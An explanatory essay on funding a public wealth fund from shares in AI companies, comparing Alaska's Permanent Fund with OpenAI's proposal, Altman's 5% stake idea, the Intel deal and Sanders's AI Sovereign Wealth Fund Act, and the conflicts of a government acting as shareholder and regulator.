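Alaska's constitution requires the state to put at least 25% of its mineral royalties into the Permanent Fund. A royalty is the landowner's cut of the value of what a company extracts, owed even if the company makes no profit. Justia's *2018 Alaska Statutes* (2018) shows that a later law raised the fund's share to half for a second group of leases. The fund began in February 1977 with $734,000. According to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026), it held $91.9 billion on 30 June 2026, or roughly $124,000 per Alaskan.

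The spending rule lets the legislature take 5% a year of the fund's average value, which Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *FAQs & Helpful Information* defines as the average over the first five of the preceding six fiscal years. If a fund had stood at $100 billion for years and then fell to $70 billion and stayed there, the state could still take $5 billion the following year. The draw would then shrink by $0.3 billion a year until it reached $3.5 billion. Under this rule, the fund keeps its value after inflation only if it earns 5% a year above inflation, which is more than Norway's fund has earned.

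The latest draw was $3.8 billion, about two thirds of the state's unrestricted revenue. Most of the draw pays for public services. In October 2026, nearly 600,000 Alaskans began receiving a $1,000 dividend and $200 of energy relief (Newsroom America, *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief*, 2026). Together these payments cost about $720 million, less than a fifth of a $3.8 billion draw.

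The dividend has varied far more than the fund. It was $992 in 2020, $3,284 in 2022 and $1,312 in 2023, according to the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*. Averaging keeps the draw steady, so these swings come mostly from politics. State law sets a formula for the dividend, but legislators have not followed it for a decade and now choose the amount each year. In 2025 the governor, following the formula, proposed roughly $3,900. The legislature paid $1,000, the smallest dividend in the state's history after inflation, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025).

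Legislators also skipped a transfer of about $1.6 billion that would have protected the fund's principal against inflation in fiscal 2026. A dividend paid through the budget competes with schools and roads for funding and is easy to cut when revenue is short.

### What OpenAI proposed

OpenAI's proposed Public Wealth Fund would give every citizen a stake in the growth AI produces, including people who own no investments. In the passage Gardels quotes, OpenAI writes that the fund "could invest in diversified, long-term assets", holding both AI companies and the wider set of firms that adopt AI. Its returns "could be distributed directly to citizens". OpenAI wrote only that policymakers and AI companies should decide together how best to seed the fund, without specifying where the money would come from.

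Investing broadly is a sensible part of the design, because competition among AI developers leaves savings with the firms that use AI, and a fund that held only OpenAI and Anthropic would miss those savings.

OpenAI did not specify most other details, including the fund's starting size, spending rule and manager, and the word "could" makes even the citizen dividend optional. Paying "every citizen" would exclude foreign residents, whereas Alaska pays people who have lived in the state for a full calendar year and intend to stay.

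It is odd that OpenAI's proposal leaves open how to seed the fund, because Sam Altman had already suggested a way. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the proposal as a revival of his American Equity Fund. Gardels reports that Altman would fill such a fund by taxing companies above a certain size at 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares. OpenAI kept the fund but left out the tax. It has since reportedly discussed donating 1% to 5% of its own shares (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*).

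### What the sums come to

Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026. A 5% stake would be worth $42.6 billion, enough for a one-time payment of roughly $125 to each of about 342 million US residents. If the fund instead kept the shares and paid out 5% of their value a year, each resident would get about $6 a year. Adding 5% of Anthropic, at its value after the first day of trading, would bring the annual payment to about $19. If OpenAI alone grew to ten times its March value, the 5% stake would pay each resident about $62 a year.

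A dividend of $1,000 for every resident would cost $342 billion a year. The fund it would take depends on how much of its value the government spends:

| Share of the fund paid out each year | Fund needed per resident | Fund needed in total | Number of 5% OpenAI stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, Alaska's rule | $20,000 | $6.8 trillion | 161 |
| 3%, Norway's rule | $33,300 | $11.4 trillion | 268 |
| 2%, roughly the dividends and interest Norway's fund received in 2025 | $50,000 | $17.1 trillion | 401 |
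| 0.8%, what Alaska paid to individuals in October 2026 | $128,000 | $44 trillion | about 1,000 |

Even the smallest of these funds is worth eight times OpenAI's March valuation. That is close to the $7 trillion that Senator Bernie Sanders expects from his bill, which would take half the shares of the large AI companies.

The table's third row is relevant to an objection that the blogger Cameron raises in *Silicon Valley Socialism* (2026). Technology companies reinvest most of their profits and pay very little in dividends, so a fund made up of their shares would have to sell some every year to pay citizens close to 5% of its value. This is true, but selling shares is a normal way to draw income from a portfolio. A fund that sells 5% of its shares in a year when they rise 8% ends the year worth more than it began. Its stake in the companies shrinks, however. A fund that starts with 5% of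 OpenAI and sells a twentieth of its holding every year would own about 3% after ten years and less than 2.5% after fourteen. The fund also couldn't sell its OpenAI shares unless the company were on the stock market or private buyers were willing to take them.

A government could also build the fund up gradually. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) proposes a fund that grows by its own returns plus a fixed fraction of the revenue from a tax on automation. If such a fund earned the 4.5% real return of Norway's fund and paid nothing out for 30 years, it would need deposits of about $112 billion a year to reach $6.8 trillion in today's money. Starting it with a 5% stake in OpenAI would cut the deposits to about $109 billion a year, which is still more than 30 times what a 3% levy on the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic would raise. The money would therefore have to come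 from a far wider group of companies.

Waiting 30 years hurts anyone who loses a job in the meantime. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* finds in its model that paying the revenue directly to households gives the lowest inequality but builds no public savings. Putting it in a fund increases public ownership and brings more of the capital stock back into domestic hands, but reduces inequality less in the near term. The paper treats the choice as a political one. The case for saving first is strongest if one expects wages to hold up for another decade or two and then fall sharply.

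### How far the comparison with oil holds

Advocates of an AI fund often point to Norway and Alaska. Both governments controlled the oil before any company extracted it. Norway fixes the state's stake in each field when it awards the licence, so companies know the terms before they invest. Governments do not control AI in this way. Developers own their models, companies own the chips they bought, and investors have already paid prices based on keeping the profits. To fill a fund, the US government would have to buy shares, collect them as a tax or persuade companies to give them up.

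Supporters reply that the public did supply the raw material. Sanders argues that citizens should share in the wealth because AI systems rest on the collective cultural work of creators in the country and around the world. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* lists people who bear costs and usually get none of the profit, among them writers whose work trains the models and residents near data centres who face higher electricity bills. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that many leading models learned from scientific papers, public biobanks, research software and open data, much of which taxpayers funded. It describes a familiar pattern of public risk and private reward, as in medicine, where valuable drugs often trace back to public grants.

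This is a good argument that the public deserves something, but a weaker one that the public owns a resource like an oil deposit. Oil that one company sells is gone, while a paper that one developer uses for training is still there for everyone else to read. The argument also doesn't establish how much the public is owed, and it applies equally to drug companies and to anyone who built a business on what they learned at a public university. It therefore supports taxing high profits wherever they arise at least as much as it supports a special claim on AI developers. Individual authors and artists may also prefer to be paid for their own work instead of receiving the same few dollars as everybody else.

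A more practical reply is that governments control other things AI companies need, such as land, electricity, research grants and public contracts. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* proposes that firms receiving major public research grants, public computing or procurement contracts give the fund units of ownership. This resembles an oil licence, because the company can read the terms and decline. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes similar bargains in which a chip supplier provides computing and a country opens up its land and resources, but it uses the comparison with oil as a warning.

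Malaysia already attaches conditions to foreign AI investment. Google's $15 billion project there includes a commitment to spend 600 million ringgit on water supply. The prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, has also asked two ministries to study an AI wealth fund, though Lowyat.NET's *PM: Govt Exploring AI Wealth Fund For Malaysians* (2026) reports that the government has not decided how to finance it or who would qualify. Such bargaining probably works best for a government with something scarce to offer, because data centres, unlike oil fields, can be built elsewhere.

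The value of AI companies can also disappear or move elsewhere, whereas oil stays where it is and its owner can wait out a fall in price. A developer's profits depend on staying ahead of rivals, and a competitor in another country can erase that lead within months. Zuckerman doubts there will be any profits, given how much OpenAI and Anthropic spend on computing. Schena asks what would happen to an AI fund if the companies proved uncompetitive and their shares fell. If OpenAI lost half its value, the $6 dividend would fall to $3.

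Norway avoided this problem by turning its oil money into shares in thousands of companies abroad, so its fund no longer depends on oil. A fund that only collects and holds AI shares depends on AI. OpenAI's proposal for diversified assets would help, but a fund seeded with AI shares can diversify only by selling them, and large sales push down the price.

One good reason to keep some AI shares anyway is that workers can treat the fund as insurance. If AI replaces many workers and its developers earn enormous profits, the developers' shares will be worth most when people need the money. The insurance fails if AI replaces workers but competition among developers removes their profits, because wages and shares would then fall together. In that case, shares in chipmakers and in firms that use AI may be the ones worth holding.

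The last difficulty is the federal budget. Norway's fund receives the petroleum revenue that the government doesn't need to cover the rest of its budget. The United States runs a deficit, and Zuckerman reports that economists on both left and right have warned that a federal fund would mean more debt. If the government borrowed at 4.5% and the fund earned 6.9% a year before inflation, as Norway's has since 1998, the government would gain about 2.4 cents a year on each dollar borrowed. Paying every resident $1,000 a year out of that margin would require borrowing about $14.5 trillion. The fund would also have to take risks to earn that margin. A 20% fall in the market would cost it $2.9 trillion, and the government would still owe the full debt.

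This also applies to donated shares. The government borrows nothing to get them, but it could sell them and borrow $42.6 billion less, so by keeping them it is in effect investing borrowed money. At the same interest rate and return, the public's real gain from holding the shares is about $3 per resident a year, half the payment each person would see. The donation itself is still worth $125 per resident.

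Supporters can fairly answer that the purpose is to change who owns assets, which a fund can do without making a profit on borrowed money. If higher taxes on the rich cover the interest and every resident receives the same dividend, the fund moves money towards poorer people. A government could do the same with a tax and an equal payment, without a fund. A fund adds something only if the public ends up owning assets that a later Congress finds harder to take away than a budget item. Alaska's experience is discouraging on that point because its fund has survived for fifty years, but the dividend still depends on the legislature each year.

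## How a government could come to own shares in AI companies

The American government could be given shares in AI companies, buy them, demand them in return for something a company needs, or collect them as a tax. The table compares these four routes for a 5% stake in OpenAI at its March valuation.

| Route | What the government hands over | Loss to existing shareholders | Would Congress have to act? |
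|---|---|---|---|
| Gift | Nothing | $42.6 billion, by choice | Probably, before anyone received a payment |
| Purchase | $42.6 billion | None | Yes, unless it had already approved the money |
| Bargain | A licence, contract or grant | $42.6 billion, less the value of what the company gets | Not always |
| Tax | Nothing | $42.6 billion, by law | Yes |

The public gains the full value of the shares only if the government receives them as a gift or a tax. If the government buys them at the market price, it exchanges cash for shares of equal value.

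### Gift: Sam Altman's 5%

Sam Altman first suggested a government stake in AI companies to President Trump in early 2025, according to NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*, which broke the story of the talks in June 2026. A month later, The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026), a Financial Times story, reported that Altman and his colleagues had suggested that each leading American developer put 5% of its equity into a fund like Alaska's Permanent Fund. Anthropic, Google and Meta were possible contributors. Altman had discussed public ownership with Trump, the commerce secretary Howard Lutnick and the Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, and had also spoken to Bernie Sanders.

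Nobody is known to have agreed to any of this. Both accounts rest on unnamed sources, who described the talks as early, and OpenAI declined to comment on the 5%. In June Trump said he would soon gather 12 or 15 executives to discuss giving something back to the public. The meeting had not happened by 17 June, and executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic about the idea (Mueller, 2026, *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes*). Officials also disagreed about where the shares should go. Bessent wanted them in Trump Accounts, which are federal investment accounts for children, while Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. The White House had published no details by July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

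Anthropic seems to have stayed out of talks about a government stake. A person familiar with the matter told NOTUS in June that the company was not discussing equity with the administration. A source told Reuters the same in July, according to The Standard's *Trump administration and Anthropic have not discussed the government taking a stake* (2026), and Anthropic declined to comment. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump said on 5 June he had "spoken to all of them", which is hard to reconcile with these accounts unless he meant conversations about AI in general. Anthropic doesn't oppose public ownership in principle, and its June policy framework mentioned both sovereign wealth funds and capital accounts.

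It makes sense for OpenAI to want its rivals to give up shares too. If only OpenAI did so, its shareholders would pay for public goodwill towards AI that would benefit every developer. But giving up the same percentage would cost some companies' owners more than others. At Anthropic's value after its first day of trading, 5% of the company is worth about $87.5 billion, roughly twice what OpenAI's owners would give up at the March price. Google raises another problem, because 5% of its parent company would include a share of search advertising and YouTube. It is unclear from the reports whether Altman meant whole companies or only their AI businesses.

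Shareholders could still benefit. A company that gives away 5% of its shares leaves its owners no worse off if the gift raises its total value by 5.3%, perhaps by making new data centres easier to build or a harsher law less likely. If the alternative is a 50% tax, a 5% gift breaks even once it cuts the chance of that tax by roughly ten percentage points. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, told NOTUS that the government should refuse "tip money" and take 50%.

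Giving shares to a government is also legally difficult. The sources behind both reports doubted that the administration could do it easily, and The Irish Times suggested it might need an act of Congress. The Constitution bars money from leaving the Treasury unless Congress appropriates it, so even if officials found a way to accept the shares, they could not send the dividends to households on their own authority.

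### Purchase: the Intel stake

In August 2025 the US government agreed to pay $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel, using money from existing programmes. IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026) breaks this down into $5.7 billion in grants awarded but not yet paid under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme for making military chips.

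Days earlier, Trump had called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his past ties to China. Trump has said that he then suggested the stake and Tan agreed, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Intel's shareholders gave up a tenth of the company, largely for money they had expected to receive without giving up anything. The government took no board seat or governance rights, Catenaa reported, and it promised to vote as Intel's board recommends, with limited exceptions.

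By June 2026 Intel's share price had risen about fourfold, which made the government's stake worth some $36 billion. The gain of about $27 billion comes to $78 for each American resident. In October Trump put the gain at $60 billion, which would require the shares to be worth nearly eight times what the government paid.

Repeating this with AI developers would cost far more. The government bought its Intel stake at a low price, which valued the whole company at about $90 billion. Stakes of 5% in OpenAI and Anthropic would cost about $130 billion, or 13 times what the administration had committed to all its company stakes by February. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, made the same point to Mueller about AI developers' high valuations.

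A government can buy earlier, while shares are cheap. Britain launched a £500 million fund for domestic AI start-ups in 2026. The Congressional Research Service cites a study which found that, among Chinese AI firms that received both government and private venture capital, 71% got the government money first. If Britain owned 5% of a start-up that grew to be worth £100 billion, its stake would be worth £5 billion, ten times the size of the fund. Most start-ups never come close to that value, so the fund could lose most of its money.

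### Bargain: a cut in return for a licence

The government has other things to offer besides money, including export licences, federal contracts and public land. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD, its closest American rival in AI chips, agreed to hand over 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales in China in return for permission to export them. A licensing rule followed in January 2026, and Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026) puts the government's cut under it at around 15% to 20%. Trump has said that he told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that he would not allow some sales unless the country got "a cut", according to Sen, in *Trump Floats Potential US Government Stake in Nvidia?*

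A revenue share works like Alaska's oil royalty, so the government collects nothing once sales stop. If Nvidia earns its usual margin in China, a 15% revenue share takes a fifth of what remains after the cost of making the chips. A 5% shareholding would give the public a claim on 5% of Nvidia's profit everywhere, or about $3.3 billion in the latest quarter. A 15% revenue share would raise that much only if Nvidia sold nearly $22 billion of chips in China every quarter, almost a fifth of its total sales.

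The legal basis for the 15% payment is doubtful. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and critics argued that the payment was effectively such a tax. But a company has little reason to sue if its licence is worth more to it than the payment.

The government has negotiated different terms in other deals. The Department of Energy deferred loan payments for Lithium Americas, a mining company, in exchange for warrants to buy 5% of its shares later at a fixed price. At US Steel, the government has a "golden share" that lets it veto some corporate decisions. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counts 41 companies in which the administration has taken stakes. Its analyst Tad DeHaven told CBS News that the administration did this without congressional approval, whereas Congress authorised the 2008 bank rescues.

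Washington also has power over AI developers through export controls. In June 2026 the administration imposed controls on Anthropic's most advanced models, and the company cut off access to them until the end of the month. Mueller thought such controls could be a step towards the government owning shares. Anthropic regained permission to provide the models after addressing officials' safety concerns. According to a Reuters source, shares were not discussed. Still, after such an episode a company would find it hard to refuse a request for a "voluntary" stake. If the government took a stake, it would be both shareholder and regulator, which would affect how strictly it enforced safety rules.

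### What Trump has said

In his remarks, Trump has favoured gifts and bargains over a tax. On 5 June he said it would be "a beautiful thing" for Americans to share in the AI companies, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026), and told reporters that people would like AI better if they benefited from it. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* reported that he said he and Sanders were not far apart on economics, though Trump was discussing voluntary stakes and Sanders wanted a compulsory one of 50%.

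Asked about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, Trump replied "I might. Maybe I could do that" in an interview that TIME published on 1 October, according to Stan's *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). He ruled out nationalising the leading developers, according to TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*.

On 23 November Trump told CNBC that he would have loved a stake in Nvidia but didn't want to get sued, and joked about an insider-trading case against the government. The next day he told the New York Post that it was "probably not too late". By 1 December his officials were telling Semafor to take the idea seriously, although he had not raised it with the company, according to Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026). Bessent objected that Nvidia does not need government aid.

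Trump did not specify a size, price or legal route in any of these remarks. Bessent's objection is serious because Intel agreed to its deal while waiting for government money, whereas Nvidia has plenty of money of its own. Nvidia does need permission to export, so the government would probably have to strike another bargain over licences to get a stake below the market price.

Some of Trump's allies also worry about who would control the shares after he leaves office. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, has warned of what Democrats could do with them. Progressives are already considering how to use government stakes for their own goals, according to *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* (Mueller, 2026).

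### Tax: whom the Sanders bill would catch

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, S. 4825, on 18 June 2026. It would make AI companies pay a tax in shares until the Treasury owned half of each company. Sanders wants the public to gain control as well as income. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, published by his Senate office, he argues that the American people must be able to slow AI down.

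The tax in the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would apply to any corporation or partnership with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from four broadly defined lines of business.

| Line of business | What counts | Who would probably qualify |
|---|---|---|
| AI data centres | Sites that develop or run AI models at scale, or that draw more than 20 megawatts and have high-power or liquid-cooled equipment | Cloud companies |
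| AI computing infrastructure | Chips, computers, networking and storage for those sites or for large-scale AI work | Nvidia, AMD |
| AI services | Developing, distributing or selling a model trained with at least 10^25 calculations | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google |
| Advanced robotics | Researching or making AI-guided machines for commercial or industrial use | Large robot makers |

The computing threshold of 10^25 calculations applies only to AI services. A cluster of 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 calculations a second would reach it in about 28 hours. The Treasury would adjust the figure each year as training methods improved.

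The $200 million threshold is low for a bill aimed at the largest companies. OpenAI takes in that much in under two days at its third-quarter pace. The bill adds together the receipts of companies under common control, so an owner could not avoid the tax by splitting up a business. Buyers would also have to report large purchases of AI products (above $25 million, according to the sponsor's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*), which would help the Treasury identify who owes the tax.

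A company that moved abroad would still count as American if its former shareholders owned more than half of the new parent, or if it still had its management and substantial business in the United States. The rule would not apply to companies with substantial business in their new home country. This suggests that the drafters had American companies in mind, but the main definition covers "any corporation". Read literally, that definition would include the Taiwanese and Korean firms that make AI chips, and Washington would struggle to make them issue shares.

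### How the shares would reach the Treasury

The company would pay with newly issued shares. If it has S shares and the government is to own a fraction f of the enlarged total,

new shares = S × f ÷ (1 − f).

A company worth $100 billion with 1,000 million shares would have to issue another 1,000 million to the Treasury for the Treasury to own half. Issuing 500 million would give the Treasury only a third of the enlarged total of 1,500 million. If the company later gives its staff 100 million shares, the bill makes it issue another 100 million to the Treasury, as the last column of the table shows.

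| | Before the tax | After the tax | After the staff award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private shareholders | 1,000 million (100%) | 1,000 million (50%) | 1,100 million (50%) |
| Treasury | 0 | 1,000 million (50%) | 1,100 million (50%) |
| Price per share | $100 | $50 | $45.45 |
| Founder with 100 million shares | 10%, worth $10 billion | 5%, worth $5 billion | 4.5%, worth $4.5 billion |

The company itself loses no cash. Its existing shareholders lose half their wealth in it, and the Treasury gains the same amount.

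The drafters blocked several ways of avoiding the tax. A company could not reduce what it owed by buying back its own shares first, and limits in its charter on issuing shares would not apply. If employees received options before the tax and exercised them afterwards, the matching rule would apply. If a company underpaid, the Treasury would calculate a penalty as though the government's share were 60%, which in this example means 1,500 million new shares instead of 1,000 million.

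Sanders describes the tax as one-time, but the matching rule would keep charging companies that raise money by selling shares. Suppose the company above, after the tax, wants $10 billion from new investors. It has to issue about 222 million shares to them and the same number to the Treasury, and the price falls from $50 to $45. The earlier private shareholders lose $5 billion and the Treasury gains $5 billion. On a share sale the size of Anthropic's record listing, the transfer would be about $41 billion. Companies would have a strong reason to borrow instead, and heavily indebted companies are more likely to fail when revenue drops.

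The bill would also apply to new companies as they grew past $200 million in sales. For investors this would work like a 50% tax on profits, so they would not back a start-up unless they expected it to earn at least twice the return they require. They would probably still back the leading AI developers, since a very successful one earns many times the normal return, but they would be less likely to back a small rival with modest prospects. The threshold is also abrupt. A company with $199 million of AI sales would owe nothing, but if it sold $2 million more, its owners would lose half the company.

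Ordinary savers who own shares would lose too. According to the Congressional Research Service, eight large technology companies make up more than 40% of the S&P 500, an index of big American companies. Someone with $100,000 in a fund that tracks the index has over $40,000 in those companies and would lose half of the portion that came from their AI businesses. If the loss were $10,000, a $1,000 annual payment would take ten years to cover it. Most Americans own few shares or none, so the majority would gain.

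### Breaking up companies and voting the shares

An AI company would have 90 days to separate from any other business. It could not finance other kinds of company, or share directors or enter joint ventures with them. Google would have to split its AI models and data centres from its search engine, and the tax would then fall only on the AI part. Large companies normally take many months to separate a division. A company could not put off the tax by missing the deadline, because the Treasury would collect it at the separation or the deadline, whichever came first.

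One condition in the bill looks like a drafting mistake. No entity engaged in any other business may "hold" an AI company, but the bill does not define holding as control. Taken literally, this could stop an insurance company from owning Nvidia shares.

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would run the fund and vote its shares. The president would choose the members, with Senate approval, from lists by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to one party. Members would serve five-year terms. They could not own AI shares, have worked for an AI company in the two years before their appointment, or take a job with one for five years after leaving.

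Because the Treasury would receive every class of share in proportion, founders could not keep control through special shares with extra votes. Half the votes is enough to block any proposal that needs a majority, and it would often be enough to win because some private shareholders don't vote. If the owners of 80% of the private shares voted, the commission would cast 56% of the votes.

The commission would also elect as many directors as its shares allowed. They would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even when this hurt profits, and shareholders could not sue them for it. Other investors would probably pay less for shares in such a company, so the fund's estimated value of $7 trillion at June prices is likely too high.

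### Where $350 billion a year would come from

The bill would let Congress spend 5% of the fund's average market value each year, less running costs. For a $7 trillion fund, 5% is $350 billion, or about $1,020 per resident. Congress would have to approve the money every year and could spend it on health care or housing instead of payments to residents. The bill averages the fund's value over twelve months, compared with five years in Alaska, so a slump in AI shares would cut the payout quickly.

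The fund would own shares, not cash, and the bill provides that no payout "shall require the sale" of them. If the cash came from dividends, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year, twice what the fund needs, because private shareholders would receive the same dividend on each share. That is about 2.7 times Nvidia's annual profit at its latest quarterly rate, and more than the nearly $600 billion of AI-related investment expected in the United States in 2026. Rinehart told Mueller that he expects no normal dividends from AI companies for a very long time.

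The commission could still sell shares, since the wording seems to remove any duty to sell without forbidding it. To raise $350 billion, it would have to sell shares each year worth more than four times what Anthropic sold in its listing, and the public's stake would fall from half to about 30% in ten years.

Alternatively, the government could borrow to fund the payouts and keep its shares, much as rich owners borrow against theirs. At 4.5% interest, each year's payout would add about $16 billion to annual interest costs. This works only while the shares grow in value faster than the debt grows.

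The last possibility is a smaller payment, of about $410 a year for each resident if the companies paid dividends worth 2% of their value. Paying the promised $1,000 would therefore require selling shares, borrowing or far higher profits than AI companies make today. Sanders's office also says that the companies, not the federal government, would bear any losses. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but if they halved in value, the payment to residents would halve too.

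### Whether the Constitution allows it

The Congressional Research Service notes that companies or their shareholders may challenge the bill's constitutionality, but does not discuss the grounds. Challengers would probably argue that the bill imposes an unlawful direct tax and takes property without compensation.

The Constitution requires Congress to divide a direct tax among the states by population. The Sixteenth Amendment exempts income taxes, but a tax on half a company's shares is not a tax on income. A $7 trillion tax divided by population comes to about $20,500 a person, so Vermont, for example, would owe roughly $13 billion whether or not it had any AI companies. A tax on particular companies can't be divided this way, so the bill would fail if judges decided that its tax was direct.

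Sanders's drafters call the tax an excise on "systemically important AI activity". An excise is a tax on an activity, and Congress only has to apply it uniformly across the country. There is precedent for this reading. In *Flint v. Stone Tracy* (1911), the Supreme Court upheld a tax on doing business as a corporation, even though Congress had measured it by income. After the First World War, Congress also charged companies an excise of $1 for every $1,000 of the value of their capital stock. Opponents would answer that a tax that takes half of a company is a tax on property, whatever its label.

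The other argument rests on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. If the transfer counted as a taking, the government would owe about what the shares were worth, and the public would gain nothing. Supporters would reply that taxes are not takings, as the Supreme Court repeated in *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013). Opponents would cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Court treated a rule that made raisin growers hand over part of their crop as a taking. The Sanders bill would likewise require companies to provide shares rather than money. But existing shareholders would keep every share they own, and the Treasury would receive only new ones.

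The direct-tax argument looks more dangerous to the bill, because the old excises that support the bill were so much smaller. Sanders could not easily recast the tax as one on unrealised gains either. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), four of the nine justices said that income must be realised, for instance through a sale, before Congress can tax it without dividing the tax among the states by population. He could improve the bill's chances by letting companies pay in cash or by basing the tax on each year's AI sales.

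The commission's independence is also open to challenge. Under the bill, a president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court has been narrowing Congress's power to protect officials in this way. Without that protection, a president could replace the people who vote half the shares in every large AI company.

### What happens in January 2027

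S. 4825 will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, because unpassed bills do not carry over. Sanders would have to reintroduce it, and he would also need a sponsor in the House, where tax bills must start. Democrats will control both houses in the next Congress, but most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate. A special budget procedure lets some tax bills pass with a simple majority, but Trump could still veto the bill, and overriding him would take two thirds of both houses.

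A compulsory 50% transfer is therefore very unlikely to become law before 2029. DeHaven expects the new Congress to investigate the stakes the administration has already taken. Earlier this year, Democrats asked for documents on the administration's investments in three mining and magnet companies. A fund for donated shares would face fewer constitutional problems than Sanders's tax, but it would still need companies willing to give and approval from Congress for any payments.

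## The government as both shareholder and regulator

However the government came to own shares in AI companies, it would profit when they grew. It would also have to decide whether to stop them selling a dangerous model, which of them to buy from, and whether to save one that was failing. This is a conflict of interest, because the government's own stake could bias a judgement that the public relies on. The argument that the bias would do harm has four premises:

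1. The government gains when the company's profits or share price rise.
2. The same government makes decisions that move them, through safety rules, export licences, contracts and emergency loans.
3. The officials who make those decisions care about the gain.
4. Nothing keeps that interest away from the decisions.

The government already has a financial interest in AI companies through corporation tax, which takes $21 of every $100 of taxable profit. A 5% stake would add a claim on $3.95 of the remaining $79, and a 50% stake would add a claim on $39.50. A small stake therefore barely changes what the government gains from the success of AI as a whole. A stake matters more when the government chooses between companies. Moving a contract from one profitable American developer to another leaves tax revenue about the same, but a stake in one of them gives the government a reason to prefer it.

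It is harder to tell whether officials care about the gain, since they don't receive the dividends. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*, reports that federal budget rules treat a purchase of shares as spending and provide very few ways to record the returns. The Intel stake had risen from $8.9 billion to $42 billion by July, but no budget document showed it. Politicians can still claim credit for a rising share price, as Trump often does with Intel's. If a fund paid every resident a dividend, voters would care about the price too.

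### What the government owns now

The Cato Institute's count of 41 companies is the highest available. In July the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, had found 30 deals worth $26.7 billion. The deals are hard to count because some are closer to outline terms than to signed contracts. These include nine that the Commerce Department announced with quantum computing companies in a single week.

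Congress has approved very little of the government's shareholding. Of the four agencies that made the deals, only the Development Finance Corporation has clear legal authority to own shares, which Congress gave it in 2018 for projects abroad. Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, is suing over that company's deal, which he alleges is unlawful, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lawsuit alleges Trump strong-armed Intel*. Patterson and Mallaby explain in *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* that a House bill to renew the Defense Production Act would give the existing stakes a legal framework.

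No single official is accountable for the portfolio, and the government publishes no complete list of it. Roytburg found that the Council on Foreign Relations keeps the most complete public record. Private companies in which the government holds shares do not report those holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator. Even at Intel, the government has no right to inside information.

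The rescue fund that Congress created in 2008 had much closer supervision. It had a special inspector general who reported every quarter, an oversight panel and regular audits. Even so, the inspector general told Congress in 2009 that taxpayers were not learning what the recipients did with their money.

### Blocking a dangerous model

The Commerce Department would face this conflict most directly. It made 17 of the 30 deals, owns the Intel shares and administers export controls on chips. Under the Frontier Act, as introduced in July, the commerce secretary could also suspend a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

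A larger government stake would weigh more heavily on that decision, because larger payments to residents would make regulation politically harder. If the government owned 5% of OpenAI and paid each resident $6 a year, a suspension that cut the company's value by a fifth would reduce the payment by a little over $1. An official would be unlikely to risk a catastrophe over that amount. Under the Sanders bill, a safety rule that cut the value of AI shares by 10% would reduce each resident's payment by about $100 a year, and constituents would complain to members of Congress.

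As an owner, a government has a stronger reason than private shareholders to be careful, provided its officials look beyond the next payment. If a model causes a disaster, private shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, whereas a government also has to deal with the damage.

Washington can also be lenient with AI companies without owning shares in them. Trump resists limits on the industry because he sees it as vital to global competition and to the stock market, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). When the heads of the leading developers called for a slower pace in September, he replied that strong regulation would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Yet in June his administration had restricted Anthropic's most advanced models, also without owning any part of the company. Owning shares would add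 one more pressure to those that already exist, and it might not be the strongest.

The government's cut of Nvidia's chip sales in China creates a sharper conflict of interest than a small stake would. Washington collects about $15 for every $100 of sales it permits, whereas a 5% stake would give it a claim on about $2.80 of profit at the company's latest margin.

Trump's worry about being sued over an Nvidia stake and his joke about insider trading point to a real problem, because officials know before the market does whether they will approve sales to China. If the government bought 5% of Nvidia just before an approval that raised the price by 10%, it would gain $5 billion for every $1 trillion of the company's value, at the expense of the sellers. It is unclear whether a court would let them sue the government.

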